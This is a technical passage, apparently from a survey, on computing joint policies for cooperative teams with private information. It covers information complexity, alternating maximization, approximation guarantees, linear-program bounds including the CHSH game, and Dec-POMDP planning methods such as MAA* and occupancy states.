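For two agents with three actions and 20 observations each, the planner evaluates 3,600 actions for the better-informed agent and 60 for the other. Without sharing, the team has about 10¹⁹ joint policies.

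Peralez and colleagues state that the running time is linear in the number of agents, actions and nodes, where a node is one combination of what an agent knows and what the agents below it do. This is correct, but the number of nodes can grow exponentially with the number of agents. If each of $n$ agents makes one of $T$ observations, the top agent alone has $T^n A^{n-1}$ nodes with $A$ actions to evaluate at each, or $(AT)^n$ evaluations in total. This equals the size of the payoff table, which is about 3.5 billion for ten agents with three actions and three observations. The chain thus removes the exponential dependence on the number of observations but not on the number of agents. In problems with many steps, the bound is also exponential in the number of steps. Peralez and colleagues merge nodes that imply the same beliefs, much as a planner merges types, but this does not improve the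 worst case.

Their experiments show the saving and its limit. They used versions of standard 30-step problems in which information passes up a chain. The planner repeatedly improves its plan for one step, which involves solving cooperative Bayesian games. The table gives the time for one update. The other two columns give times for planners that solve the same games with mixed-integer programs or by enumeration. Every method ran on a single processor core with a 30-minute limit.

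| Problem | Agents | Using the chain | Mixed-integer program | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 0.18 s | 1.63 s | over the limit |
| Tiger | 3 | 1.05 s | 142 s | over the limit |
| Tiger | 4 | 6.28 s | over the limit | over the limit |
| Tiger | 6 | 913 s | over the limit | over the limit |
| Recycling | 3 | 0.05 s | 19.3 s | 144 s |
| Recycling | 4 | 0.19 s | 836 s | over the limit |
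| Recycling | 6 | 1.91 s | over the limit | over the limit |
| Recycling | 8 | 138 s | over the limit | over the limit |

In the tiger problem, adding a third agent multiplies the time by about six, and so does adding a fourth. Adding two more multiplies it by 145. In the recycling problem, going from six agents to eight multiplies the time by 72. The largest team in the experiments had ten agents. Its problem was about devices that share a radio channel, and each update took 140 seconds.

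The plans were at least as good as those of the other two planners wherever those planners finished. In the two-agent tiger problem, the plan was worth 112.5, compared with 91.8 for the planner that used mixed-integer programs, probably because the new planner's updates were faster and it had time for more of them. Peralez and colleagues also compared their planner with two learning methods that scale to large teams but guarantee only a local optimum. Their planner matched or beat both methods in every setting in their summary table except the three-agent radio problem, where it scored 23.24 and one of the learning methods scored 23.27.

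### Information complexity

Many teams have neither a complete chain nor a signal that reveals most of what matters. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a number called *information complexity* ($\kappa$) to measure how unevenly such a team is informed. The paper treats the team as a single player who, when acting for agent 2, forgets what agent 1 saw.

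To compute $\kappa$, the planner writes the game as a tree in which chance draws the joint type and the agents then act in turn, without seeing one another's actions. An *information set* is a group of positions that the acting agent cannot tell apart. In a one-shot game, each agent has one information set for each of its types. The planner links two positions at the same depth if they lie in the same information set or lead to positions that do. Each connected group of positions is a *public state*. For each public state, the planner counts the information sets on the paths that lead there, leaving out any information set if a later one reveals both it and the action taken there. The largest count is $\kappa$.

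In the firefighting game, $\kappa$ is 3. When agent 2 sees flames, the relevant information sets are its own and both of agent 1's, since agent 2 cannot tell which of agent 1's occurred. For two agents with $T$ types each, $\kappa$ is $T + 1$ if every joint type can occur. If agent 2 learns agent 1's type, $\kappa$ falls to 2, however many types there are. A common signal also lowers $\kappa$ if it rules out some types, because only types consistent with the same signal value are counted together.

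Carminati and colleagues build a representation of the team's possible plans whose size is at most

$$|\mathcal{H}|\,(b+1)^{\kappa+1},$$

where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of positions in the tree and $b$ is the largest number of options at any of them. The exponential factor arises because, at each of up to $\kappa$ information sets, the team either takes one of at most $b$ actions or never gets there. For two agents with 20 types and three actions, the number of such combinations is at most $4^{21}$, or about 4 × 10¹², without sharing. If one agent learns the other's type, it is at most 16.

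The representation also works for a team playing against an opponent, and Carminati and colleagues tested it on card and dice games. In the four games below, two players cooperate against a third. The older method, column generation, starts with a few joint policies and adds better ones as needed. The times include building the representation and solving the game to within 0.0001.

| Game | Positions | $\kappa$ | New representation | Column generation |
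|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 8 ranks | 8,401 | 16 | 98 s | 0.3 s |
| Kuhn poker, 12 ranks | 33,001 | 24 | out of memory | 1.4 s |
| Liar's dice, four-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | 151 s | over 3 hours |
| Leduc poker, up to five bets per round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 43 s | over 6 hours |

The Leduc game has about 40 times as many positions as the larger Kuhn game, yet the new method solves the Leduc game in under a minute and runs out of memory on the Kuhn game. A planner can therefore use $\kappa$ to choose between the two methods before running either.

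$\kappa$ can be small relative to the tree and still be too large for practical computation. In four-player Texas hold'em with two teams of two, each player holds one of 1,326 possible hands, so $\kappa$ is at most 2,652, which Carminati and colleagues note is much smaller than the number of positions. They show that when all of a team's actions are public, as in poker, the base of the exponential falls to 3, but a computation of size $3^{2652}$ is still far beyond any computer.

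Carminati and colleagues give two arguments that no method can do much better, and both apply to a team without an opponent. The first is that no method has a running time equal to some function of $\kappa$ alone times a fixed power of the size of the tree, so the number of actions has to stay in the base of the exponential. This assumes that no method with a running time of that form can decide whether a graph contains $\kappa$ vertices that are all joined to one another. The second argument rules out any running time that grows more slowly than exponentially in $\kappa$, but it assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it lost its support with the refutation that Fortnow and Gasarch wrote about in October 2026. The hypothesis implies the first argument's assumption, but that assumption can be true even though the hypothesis is false.

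## Searching without a guarantee and judging the result

When a game is too large to solve exactly and has no structure to exploit, a planner can still search for a good joint policy. The usual methods are fast, but they do not show how far the result is from the best policy. To judge the result, the planner has to compare it with simpler policies and with upper bounds.

### Improving one agent at a time

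In *alternating maximization*, the agents take turns replacing their policies with a best response to the others:

1. Start with any joint policy.
2. Pick an agent and hold the other policies fixed. For each type of this agent and each action it could take there, add up the contributions of all joint types that include that type.
3. Give each type the action with the largest sum, but keep the current action unless another is strictly better.
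4. Move on to the next agent. Stop when every agent has had a turn without changing anything.

With the other policies fixed, the value splits into one part for each type of the agent whose turn it is. Step 3 lowers none of these parts, so the value never falls, and it strictly rises whenever a policy changes. The search therefore never returns to a joint policy it has left. Since there are finitely many joint policies, the search must stop, and it stops at an agent-by-agent optimum. Without the rule about ties, agents could keep switching between equally good actions forever.

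One turn takes about $A\,T^n$ additions, or 1,200 for two agents with three actions and 20 types each. In the firefighting game, suppose both agents start with a policy of always staying at house 2 and agent 1 has the first turn.

| Turn | Change | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3.00 |
| Agent 1 | Goes to house 1 when it sees flames | 3.05 |
| Agent 2 | Goes to house 3 when it sees flames | 3.08 |
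| Agent 1 | Returns to always staying | 3.10 |
| Agent 2 | None | 3.10 |

The search also reaches the best plan from each of the other fifteen starting points, whichever agent goes first, because this game has only one agent-by-agent optimum.

Most games have several plans that no agent can improve by changing its own part alone, and Saldi warns that the search then usually ends at one that is not the best. In the game with two houses, the agents earn 2 together at the large house, 1 together at the small one and 0 if they separate. A search that starts with both at the small house stays there. If they start at different houses, the first to move joins the other, so both end up where the second agent started. Two of the four starting points therefore lead to the small house.

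The agents must also take turns. If they start at different houses and both respond at the same time, they keep swapping places and earn 0 every time.

### Restarts and cross-entropy search

The obvious remedy is to run the search from many random starting points and keep the best result. In the game with two houses, the chance that ten runs all end at the small house is less than one in a thousand.

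Restarts are less effective for large teams. Suppose 20 agents earn 2 only if all of them go to the large house, 1 if all go to the small house, and 0 otherwise. If at least two agents start at each house, no single agent can change the payoff by switching houses, and the search stops immediately at 0. Only 21 of about a million starting points lead to the large house, so the planner needs about 50,000 runs on average to find it.

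*Cross-entropy search* keeps a probability for every action at every type, starting with all actions equally likely. In each round the planner draws perhaps a few hundred joint policies from these probabilities, evaluates them and keeps the best tenth. It then moves each probability towards the action's frequency among the policies it kept. When the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the planner stops and returns the best joint policy it has drawn.

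If the planner draws 100 plans in the two-agent game, about 25 of them send both agents to the large house. The best ten therefore all do so, and the method raises the probability of choosing that house. But it records only how often each action appears in good plans, not which actions appear together. When two people meet in a corridor, about half of the best plans have both keep left and half have both keep right, so the probabilities stay near one half until random variation in the draws favours one side. With the 20 agents, a first round of 1,000 draws almost certainly contains only plans that score zero, so the method has nothing to learn from. In the random games of Oliehoek and colleagues, Max-Sum found better plans than either of these methods.

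### A starting point with a guarantee

If no payoff is negative, a suitable starting point guarantees two agents a fixed fraction of the best value. Lall (2006) gives a simple version in *Decentralized Control*. Agent 1 chooses its best response to a teammate who picks each action with equal probability, and agent 2 then chooses its best response to agent 1. If agent 2 has $A$ actions, the result is worth at least $1/A$ of the best value.

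To see why, suppose agent 1 follows the best plan while agent 2 acts at random. At every joint type, agent 2 takes the action from the best plan with probability $1/A$, and its other actions cannot produce a negative payoff. The team's expected payoff is therefore at least $1/A$ of the best value. Agent 1's best response to agent 2's random play is worth at least as much, and replacing that random play with a best response to agent 1 does not lower the value. For two agents with three actions each, this guarantees a third of the best value, compared with a ninth if both act at random.

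Cogill and Lall, in *Decentralized Stochastic Decision Problems and Polynomial Optimization*, start instead from the solution of a linear program. They guarantee the same fraction of the program's upper bound, which may be higher than the best value.

In both examples, the result is better than the guarantee. In the game with two houses, agent 1 expects 1 from the large house and 0.5 from the small one, so it chooses the large house and agent 2 follows. In the firefighting game, agent 1 decides to stay at house 2 whatever it sees, and agent 2's response completes the best plan.

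Other games come close to the worst case. Suppose the team earns 1 if both agents go to the large house and 0 if only agent 1 does. If agent 1 goes to the small house, the team earns 0.51 when agent 2 is at the large house and 0.52 when both are at the small one. If agent 2 chooses at random with equal odds, agent 1 expects 0.5 from the large house and 0.515 from the small one. Agent 1 therefore chooses the small house, and agent 2's best response is to join it. Neither can improve the result by switching alone, so the team earns 0.52 instead of the 1 it could have earned.

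With $n$ agents, all but one start at random, and the guaranteed fraction falls to $1/A^{n-1}$, or 1/19,683 for ten agents with three actions each. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) finds a similar decline for teams that face an opponent, and proves that a deterministic starting point guarantees nothing. In its example, the opponent has only one action, so the game is an ordinary cooperative one in which the team earns 1 if all members choose the same action. If every member chooses uniformly at random, none can gain by changing alone, and ten members with three actions each again earn 1/19,683 on average. A planner can avoid this outcome by making the first agent commit to one action, even though all are equally good, because the others then do best by matching it.

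The guarantee also requires that no payoff be negative. Adding a constant to every payoff can meet this condition, but it weakens the guarantee. If payoffs lie between −10 and 0 and the best plan is worth −4, adding 10 makes that plan worth 6. A guarantee of half the best value then ensures only 3, which is −7 in the original game.

Some payoffs allow a guarantee that does not depend on the number of actions. *A Class of Team Problems with Discrete Action Spaces* (de Waal and van Schuppen, 2000) studies multimodular payoffs, a discrete counterpart of the smooth convex costs for which Radner's theorem holds, and relates agent-by-agent optima to the best team decision for a class of such problems. According to Lall, two-agent games with multimodular payoffs are still NP-hard, but an efficient method always achieves at least a third of the best value, however many types and actions there are.

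### How hard it is to reach an equilibrium

Alternating maximization always reaches an agent-by-agent optimum, but the proof allows it to pass through exponentially many joint policies first. For teams with many agents, there may be no efficient way to find such an optimum exactly. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, cite a 2021 result by Babichenko and Rubinstein that finding an equilibrium in games with many players and identical payoffs is CLS-hard, even if players may randomize. CLS is the overlap of two classes of search problems, PLS and PPAD. PLS contains problems that repeated local improvements are certain to solve eventually, and PPAD includes finding an equilibrium between players with different interests. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the hardest problems in CLS.

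An approximate equilibrium is much easier to reach in a team. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and an agent changes its policy only if this raises the team's value by at least 0.01. The value cannot rise by more than 1, so the search stops after at most 100 changes, and no agent can then gain 0.01 or more by changing alone. This argument relies on every change raising the same value, so it doesn't apply when two teams of two play against each other and one team's gain is the other's loss. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that in such games finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete when the permitted error shrinks as an inverse power of the game's size.

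The limit of 0.01 applies to an agent's average loss over its types, so an agent could still lose a lot at a rare type. The planner can limit the loss at each type separately, but this may take more changes. If an agent has 20 equally likely types, correcting a loss of 0.01 at one of them raises the value by only 0.0005, so the planner may make up to 2,000 changes. If some types have a probability of one in a trillion, the bound on the number of changes is too large to be useful.

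*Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, October 2026) gives a polynomial-time method for two-player Bayesian games with two actions per type. It finds strategies under which no type, even a rare one, can gain more than 0.191 by changing its action, down from the earlier figure of 0.2. Payoffs again lie between 0 and 1, but the players need not share them.

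All types start undecided, and an undecided type may take either action with any probability from 0.191 to 0.809. If one action is at least as good for a type whatever the undecided types do within this range, the type commits to taking that action with probability 0.809. When no more types can commit, the rest toss a fair coin. The two kinds of type have the same maximum loss:

- A committed type takes the worse action 19.1 per cent of the time and loses at most 1 when it does.
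- For a type that remains undecided, neither action can be ahead by more than about 0.382, since the type would otherwise have committed. The coin picks the worse action half the time, so the average loss is at most 0.191.

Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos also cite a proof that achieving an error below about 0.088 is PPAD-hard in a wider class of games with two actions per player. That proof concerns players with different interests. For teams whose types are not extremely rare, alternating maximization achieves much smaller errors.

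An approximate equilibrium can earn a team even less than a bad exact one. In the game with two houses, each agent's better house depends on where the other goes, so each tosses a coin to choose. They earn 0.75 on average, compared with 1 if both go to the small house and 2 if both go to the large one.

### Comparing with a plan that ignores private information

A planner should first check whether the plan beats the best *constant plan*, in which each agent always takes the same action. To find the best constant plan, the planner sums each column of the table of contributions and picks the column with the largest total. In the firefighting game the totals are 2.30, 0.70, 3.00 and 2.40, so the best constant plan is for both agents to stay at house 2.

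The constant plan earns 97 per cent of the best value, because most of the payoff comes from a fire that both agents know about. A high percentage of the optimum is therefore weak evidence that a search method works well. The plan in which only agent 1 reacts to flames earns 98 per cent of the optimum but achieves only half of the possible improvement over the constant plan (0.05 out of 0.10).

Constant plans also do well because each agent knows what the others will do. In the colouring game, agent 1 can always name green and agent 2 always red. They fail only when they receive the same vertex. If every vertex has nine neighbours, they succeed 90 per cent of the time without looking at their vertices. Neither agent can improve on this by changing only its own plan, so alternating maximization stops there even if the graph is 3-colourable and a perfect plan therefore exists.

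A constant plan can even beat agents who use their information in an obvious way. Cogill and Lall consider two detectors that must identify which of four hypotheses is true. The hypotheses have probabilities of 0.39, 0.31, 0.16 and 0.14, and the team succeeds if at least one detector is right. If each detector names the most likely hypothesis given its own reading, the team succeeds with probability 0.62. If the detectors ignore their readings and always name the first and second hypotheses, it succeeds with probability 0.39 + 0.31 = 0.70. The best plan achieves 0.77, and in it the second detector never names the first hypothesis, despite it being the most likely, because the first detector already covers it.

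### Upper bounds

The easiest upper bound to compute is the pooled value. In the firefighting game it is 3.121, so a planner who has found the plan worth 3.10 knows that no other plan is better by more than 0.021.

The linear program used by Cogill and Lall gives a tighter bound. It is the mixed-integer program with fractional choices allowed, so it maximizes the expected payoff over all non-signalling patterns. If $Q(a \mid \theta)$ is the probability of joint action $a$ at joint type $\theta$, Deshpande and Kulkarni write the non-signalling condition as

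$$\sum_{a_{-i}} Q(a_i, a_{-i} \mid \theta_i, \theta_{-i}) = \sum_{a_{-i}} Q(a_i, a_{-i} \mid \theta_i, \theta'_{-i})$$

for every agent $i$, every action $a_i$ and type $\theta_i$, and any two combinations $\theta_{-i}$ and $\theta'_{-i}$ of the others' types. Every ordinary joint policy satisfies the condition, so none can be worth more than the program's maximum. With three or more agents, the planner can tighten the bound by also requiring that no group's joint behaviour depend on the types of agents outside it.

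In the example with two detectors, as in the firefighting game, the program's maximum equals the best value, which proves that the plan worth 0.77 is optimal. Each detector has ten possible readings, so enumeration would have to compare about a trillion joint policies.

Saldi's reward for randomizing gives another upper bound, since the best deterministic plan keeps its value when the reward is added to the payoff. But a reward large enough to leave only one agent-by-agent optimum can make the bound very loose. If two people in a corridor earn 1 for keeping to the same side, a reward that large, based on entropy (a standard measure of randomness), raises the bound to at least 1.19, while the pooled value gives the exact answer of 1.

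### The CHSH game

The *CHSH game*, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, shows how far the linear program's value can be from the true value. The four joint types are equally likely. The team earns 1 if both agents choose the same direction, left or right, except when both see flames, in which case they must choose different directions. Max-Sum's messages can also alternate forever in this game.

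No ordinary joint policy succeeds at all four joint types. If the agents' choices match in the three cases where at least one agent sees no flames, then both agents make the same choice whatever they see, so their choices also match when both see flames. The best value is therefore 3/4, which the agents achieve by always going left.

Entangled particles raise the value to about 0.854. Suppose each agent measures the polarization of one photon from an entangled pair and goes left or right according to the result. For a suitable pair, the results match with probability $\cos^2 d$, where $d$ is the angle between the two measurement directions. Agent 1 measures at 0° if it sees no flames and at 45° if it sees flames. Agent 2 measures at 22.5° if it sees no flames and at −22.5° if it sees flames. The directions differ by 22.5° in the three cases where the choices should match, and by 67.5° in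 the case where the choices should differ. In all four cases, the agents succeed with probability $\cos^2 22.5° \approx 0.854$. Each agent's result is equally likely to be left or right, so neither agent learns what the other saw.

A theorem by Boris Tsirelson shows that this is the most that entanglement can achieve. For any pair of measurements, the probability that the results match minus the probability that they differ equals the inner product of two unit vectors, one for each agent's type. Let $x_N$ and $x_F$ be agent 1's vectors and $y_N$ and $y_F$ agent 2's. The average advantage of success over failure is then

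$$J = \tfrac14\left[x_N \cdot (y_N + y_F) + x_F \cdot (y_N - y_F)\right] \le \tfrac14\left(|y_N + y_F| + |y_N - y_F|\right).$$

The squares of the two lengths on the right add up to 4, so the lengths add up to at most $2\sqrt2$. This gives $J \le 1/\sqrt2$, so the success probability $(1+J)/2$ is at most about 0.854. For deterministic policies, each vector is either 1 or −1. One of the two lengths is then 0 and the other is 2, so $J \le 1/2$ and the success probability is at most 0.75.

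The linear program reaches a value of 1 by assigning, at each joint type, probability one half to each of the two joint actions that succeed. Each agent then goes left half the time regardless of what the other sees, so the pattern is non-signalling, although no physical device can produce it without communication.

*Bell nonlocality and Bayesian game theory* (2012) shows that a Bayesian game can in general be rewritten as a Bell test, an experiment that checks whether shared randomness can explain a set of correlations. The players' types correspond to the choice of measurement, and their actions correspond to the results. In these terms, the limit of 0.75 is a Bell inequality.

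A plan worth 0.75 is optimal in the CHSH game, but a planner who knew only the bound of 1 could conclude that the plan might be missing a quarter of the best value. The error grows if the agents play two CHSH games at once and earn 1 only if they succeed in both. Each agent then has four types and four actions.

| Game | Best constant plan | Best joint policy | Linear program | Pooled value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
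| Firefighting | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 3.121 |
| Colouring four mutually joined vertices | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 | 1 |
| CHSH | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Two CHSH games at once | 0.5625 | 0.625 | 1 | 1 |

As the number of simultaneous games grows, the best value falls towards 0 while the linear program's maximum stays at 1. This is consistent with Cogill and Lall's guarantee because the number of actions grows too. With two agents and no negative payoffs, their plan earns at least $1/A$ of the program's maximum, so that maximum is never more than $A$ times the best value.

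The planner can tighten the program by adding copies of an agent. In the CHSH game, suppose agent 2 has two copies, one that sees flames and one that does not, and agent 1 must behave towards each as it would towards agent 2. Let $p$ be the probability that the copies make the same choice. If agent 1 sees no flames, it should match both copies. It can match both when they agree but only one when they differ, so it averages at most $1 + p$ successes. If it sees flames, it should match one copy and differ from the other, so it averages at most $2 - p$. Because the pattern is non-signalling, $p$ cannot depend on what agent 1 sees. The two cases therefore total at most 3 successes out of 4, which lowers the bound to the correct value of 0.75.

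Saldi and colleagues claimed a general theorem about how quickly such bounds approach the true value, but they withdrew their paper in June 2020 because of an error in the proof. For two agents, the bound is exact when agent 2 has one copy for each of its types. The copies' choices then form a complete policy, drawn at random independently of agent 1's type. The agents could produce the same behaviour with a shared random device, which cannot improve on the best deterministic plan. But the linear program then needs variables for every combination of the copies' actions, at least $A^T$ of them, or about 3.5 billion for three actions and 20 types.

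## Problems with many steps

A cooperative Bayesian game ends after one joint action, but most team tasks take many steps. Firefighters who leave a burning house can return later, and what they do now affects how the fire spreads and what they see next. The standard model of such tasks is the *Dec-POMDP*, or decentralized partially observable Markov decision process.

### The model

A Dec-POMDP has $n$ agents, a finite set of hidden states and a fixed number of steps $h$, called the horizon. The first state comes from a distribution that the planner knows. Each step then has four parts:

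1. Each agent chooses an action, which gives a joint action $a$.
2. The team receives a reward $R(s, a)$ that depends on the current state $s$.
3. The state changes to $s'$ with probability $\Pr(s' \mid s, a)$.
4. Each agent receives its own observation. The probabilities of the joint observation depend on $a$ and $s'$.

The agents see neither the state nor one another's actions and observations. As before, a planner computes the joint policy in advance and the agents only execute it. An agent's policy now gives an action for each observation history it could have at each step, and the joint policy's value is the expected sum of the rewards. The agent doesn't need to remember its own actions, because it can work them out from its policy and its observations.

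Once the planner has fixed the policies for all steps before step $t$, step $t$ is a cooperative Bayesian game. An agent's type is its history, and the probabilities of the joint types follow from the model and the earlier policies. The payoff $u(\theta, a)$ is the team's expected reward at step $t$ plus its expected total reward over the remaining steps. The game is static, even though the whole problem is not, because the histories are already complete when the agents act. An action's effect on later observations enters the game only through the payoff.

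*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2008) shows that a planner who solves these games in order obtains an optimal joint policy if the games have the right payoffs. But the right payoffs depend on how the team will act later, which the planner has not yet worked out.

### How fast the types multiply

If an agent can receive $Z$ observations at each step, it has $Z^{t-1}$ possible histories at step $t$. A policy for $h$ steps specifies an action for each of the $1 + Z + \dots + Z^{h-1}$ histories, so the number of policies is doubly exponential in $h$. In the tiger problem, each of the two agents has three actions (listen, open the left door, open the right door) and two observations.

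| Steps | Histories per agent at the last step | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 4 | 2,187 | about 4.8 million |
| 4 | 8 | about 14 million | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 16 | about 6 × 10¹⁴ | about 4 × 10²⁹ |
| 6 | 32 | about 10³⁰ | about 10⁶⁰ |

The number of histories grows faster when agents have more possible observations. In a standard test problem about two Mars rovers, each agent has eight possible observations at each step and therefore 4,096 possible histories by the fifth step.

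Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein proved in 2002 that deciding whether a Dec-POMDP has a joint policy of at least a given value is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Colouring games described by a short program are equally hard. A Dec-POMDP also has a short description, made up of a few small tables, but its solution has an entry for every history. No polynomial-time method exists for NEXP-complete problems, so the result is stronger than the NP-hardness of a single game. Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein showed in 2003 that approximating the best value to within a given error is just as hard. For a single agent with noisy observations, the corresponding problem is complete for PSPACE, which most researchers believe is a smaller class than NEXP.

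### The forward sweep

In 2004 Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon, Schneider and Thrun proposed solving one game per step with estimated payoffs. The planner solves the game for the first step and fixes the resulting policies. These policies determine the probabilities of the histories at the second step, so the planner can set up and solve the second game, and so on to the last step. This *forward sweep* solves only $h$ games, but it never changes earlier policies, so its result depends on the payoff estimates.

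The usual estimates assume that the agents will know more in future than they really will:

- **State revealed:** from the next step on, every agent sees the true state.
- **Observations pooled:** from the next step on, the agents share all observations immediately.
- **Observations shared late:** the agents share observations one step late, so only the newest one is private.

Extra information cannot hurt a team, so all three estimates are at least as high as the true value. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that late sharing gives the lowest of the three and revealing the state gives the highest.

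A two-step version of the firefighting game shows what goes wrong when the estimates are too high. The agents first decide whether to look at the neighbouring houses. Each agent who looks reduces the team's payoff by 0.01, and an agent who does not look learns nothing. The agents then choose where to go, as before, and the fires do not change in between. The table gives the estimated value of each first step and its true value if the team plays as well as possible afterwards.

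| Who looks | State revealed | Observations pooled | Observations shared late | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.300 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| Agent 1 | 3.290 | 3.040 | 3.040 | 3.040 |
| Agent 2 | 3.290 | 3.090 | 3.090 | 3.090 |
| Both | 3.280 | 3.101 | 3.080 | 3.080 |

A planner who assumes that the state will be revealed has no reason to give up reward to look, so the team acts without looking and earns 3.00. If the planner assumes pooling, both agents look, but they can't pool their observations, so they earn 3.08. Assuming late sharing leads to the best plan, in which only agent 2 looks, since agent 1 would ignore its observation.

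Late sharing is exact here because the only observations arrive just before the last step. In longer problems it too can overestimate, and it takes more work to compute. Koops, Jansen and colleagues (2023) note in *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A∗ for Dec-POMDPs* that computing it for the Mars rovers involves a factor of 6¹⁶, or about 2.8 trillion, which makes it infeasible for any number of steps.

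### Backtracking

The sweep becomes an exact search if the planner keeps the alternatives it did not choose and returns to them when necessary. Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein (2005) introduced this method, multi-agent A∗ (MAA∗), as the first complete and optimal heuristic search for Dec-POMDPs. It is named after A∗, a standard search algorithm.

In the two-step example with pooled estimates, the search first tries having both agents look, which has the highest estimate (3.101), and finds a complete plan worth 3.08. Having only agent 2 look has an estimate of 3.09, so the search tries that next and finds a plan worth exactly 3.09. The other two options have estimates of 3.04 and 3.00. Since no estimate is ever too low, neither can lead to a better plan, and the search stops. With the state-revealed estimates, it would have to try all four options, because even the lowest of those estimates,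 3.28, is above 3.09.

Oliehoek and colleagues treat the forward sweep and the exact search as versions of one algorithm. The forward sweep keeps only the best solution of each game, while the exact search keeps all of them.

The exact search must consider a very large number of options. In the tiger problem, one partial plan has 9 continuations at the first step, 81 at the second, 6,561 at the third and about 43 million at the fourth. Koops and colleagues therefore make the search choose one action for one history of one agent at a time. Each choice has at most three options in the tiger problem, although a complete plan takes many more choices. They also use a tighter estimate, which assumes that the agents share their observations only once, early on. Computing it requires solving a shorter Dec-POMDP, but the planner can stop that computation early and still have a valid upper bound.

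With these changes, Koops and colleagues solved the tiger problem exactly for 12 steps in 762 seconds, where earlier exact methods had reached 6 steps. The number of joint policies for 12 steps has more than 3,900 digits. In a problem about robots that collect rubbish, they reached 1,500 steps instead of 80, because merging equivalent histories keeps the number of types constant there. In the box-pushing problem, where two agents must push together to move a large box, they reached only 5 steps.

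### A thousand firefighters

For large teams, Oliehoek and colleagues combine the forward sweep with splitting payoffs among small groups. Their test problem is a row of houses whose fire levels change over time. At each step, each agent goes to one of two adjacent houses and sees flames or no flames there. A house's fire level depends on its previous level, the agents that visit it and the neighbouring fires. The team's reward at each step is the negative of the expected total fire level.

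The reward at each step splits by house, but the payoff that includes future rewards splits less well the earlier the step. A fire at house 4 can reach house 3 in one step and house 2 in two, so what happens at house 4 now affects later rewards at house 2. With enough steps left, every part of the payoff may depend on the whole team. The method therefore needs several approximations:

- It keeps the groups as small as those in the immediate reward, on the assumption that distant fires matter little.
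- It takes the payoff estimates for each pair of neighbours from a solved problem with only two agents, a technique called *transfer planning*.
- It computes the probabilities of the histories approximately.
- It solves each step's game with Max-Sum and never backtracks.

None of these comes with a useful guarantee, but together they make very large teams manageable. The table shows the largest team that can be handled for each number of steps within one hour and 2 gigabytes of memory. The last column gives the number of entries in the local contributions of two neighbours at the last step.

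| Steps | Largest team | Histories per agent at the last step | Entries per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 4 | 64 |
| 4 | 750 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 300 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 6 | 100 | 32 | 4,096 |

Earlier methods for general Dec-POMDPs had handled at most 20 agents. The running time grew linearly with the number of agents, and memory ran out before time did. Each extra agent in the row adds one pair of neighbours, but each extra step quadruples the number of entries for every pair, so the number of steps remains the bottleneck however well the payoff splits.

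With transfer planning based on late sharing, the method's plans were as good as the optimal ones on small problems, with two agents and up to six steps or three agents and up to four. Nobody has computed the optimum for hundreds of agents. Oliehoek and colleagues did not compute the best constant plan for problems of that size either, because the number of constant plans is exponential in the number of agents.

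They infer that the large plans are nearly optimal because the value for six steps is about the same as for five. This means that almost nothing is still burning at the end, which is also true of optimal plans for small teams. But a team can put out every fire by the fifth step and still have taken longer than necessary. The comparison shows that little is lost in the last step, but it doesn't bound the losses before it. An upper bound on the best value would, but none was available for teams of this size.

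The results are harder to interpret for a second test problem, in which islands in a row or a square send radio messages and neighbours that transmit at the same time block each other. The method matched the optimum wherever Oliehoek and colleagues could compute it. With three islands, however, the best constant plan was also optimal, so matching the optimum there is weak evidence that the method uses private information well.

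### Occupancy states

Another group of methods treats the whole problem as one for a single decision maker. The planner does not know what the agents will observe, but it can compute the probability of every combination of hidden state and joint history once it has fixed the policies so far. This distribution is the *occupancy state*:

$$\eta_t(s, \theta) = \Pr(s, \theta \mid \text{the policies for steps } 1 \text{ to } t-1).$$

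In the two-step firefighting problem, the occupancy state after both agents look has 16 entries, one for each hidden state and joint type. For example, the entry for no fire at either neighbour and no flames seen by either agent is 0.70 × 0.81 = 0.567.

An occupancy state and the rules chosen at that step determine the next occupancy state exactly. This makes the Dec-POMDP a deterministic planning problem whose states are distributions. The value of any fixed plan for the remaining steps is a weighted sum of the entries of the occupancy state, so the best value is the maximum of many such sums. A plan that works well at one occupancy state therefore also gives a lower bound on the best value at every other.

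In the original version of this approach, the planner chooses all agents' rules for one step in a single move, which involves solving a cooperative Bayesian game. In *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2025), Peralez, Delage and colleagues instead let the planner choose one agent's rule at a time. The agents still act simultaneously, but a problem with $n$ agents and $h$ steps takes $nh$ planning moves instead of $h$.

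Each move now takes little computation. The planner keeps a list of continuations, which fix what the remaining agents do at this step and what everyone does afterwards. For each continuation, the planner can find the agent's best action at each of its histories separately, as in a best response. It does this for every continuation and keeps the best result. The work is polynomial in the size of the occupancy state and the length of the list.

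Hard games remain hard because both the list and the occupancy state can be exponentially large. In a one-step game with two agents, an exact list for agent 1's move may need an entry for every policy of agent 2. A shorter list makes the update fast, but the result is the best only for the continuations on the list. In the original firefighting game, if the list contains only "agent 2 always stays", the planner sends agent 1 to visible flames. If it then updates the agents in turn, keeping one continuation at a time, it takes the same steps as alternating maximization.

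The implementation by Peralez and colleagues keeps only one such weighted sum per move. To avoid getting stuck, it explores at random and sometimes accepts a worse plan, though less often as time passes.

The occupancy state also grows with every step. In the tiger problem it can have 2 × 4⁹ = 524,288 entries by the tenth step, and each further step quadruples this number. A planner can reach 100 steps only by merging histories or discarding some of them.

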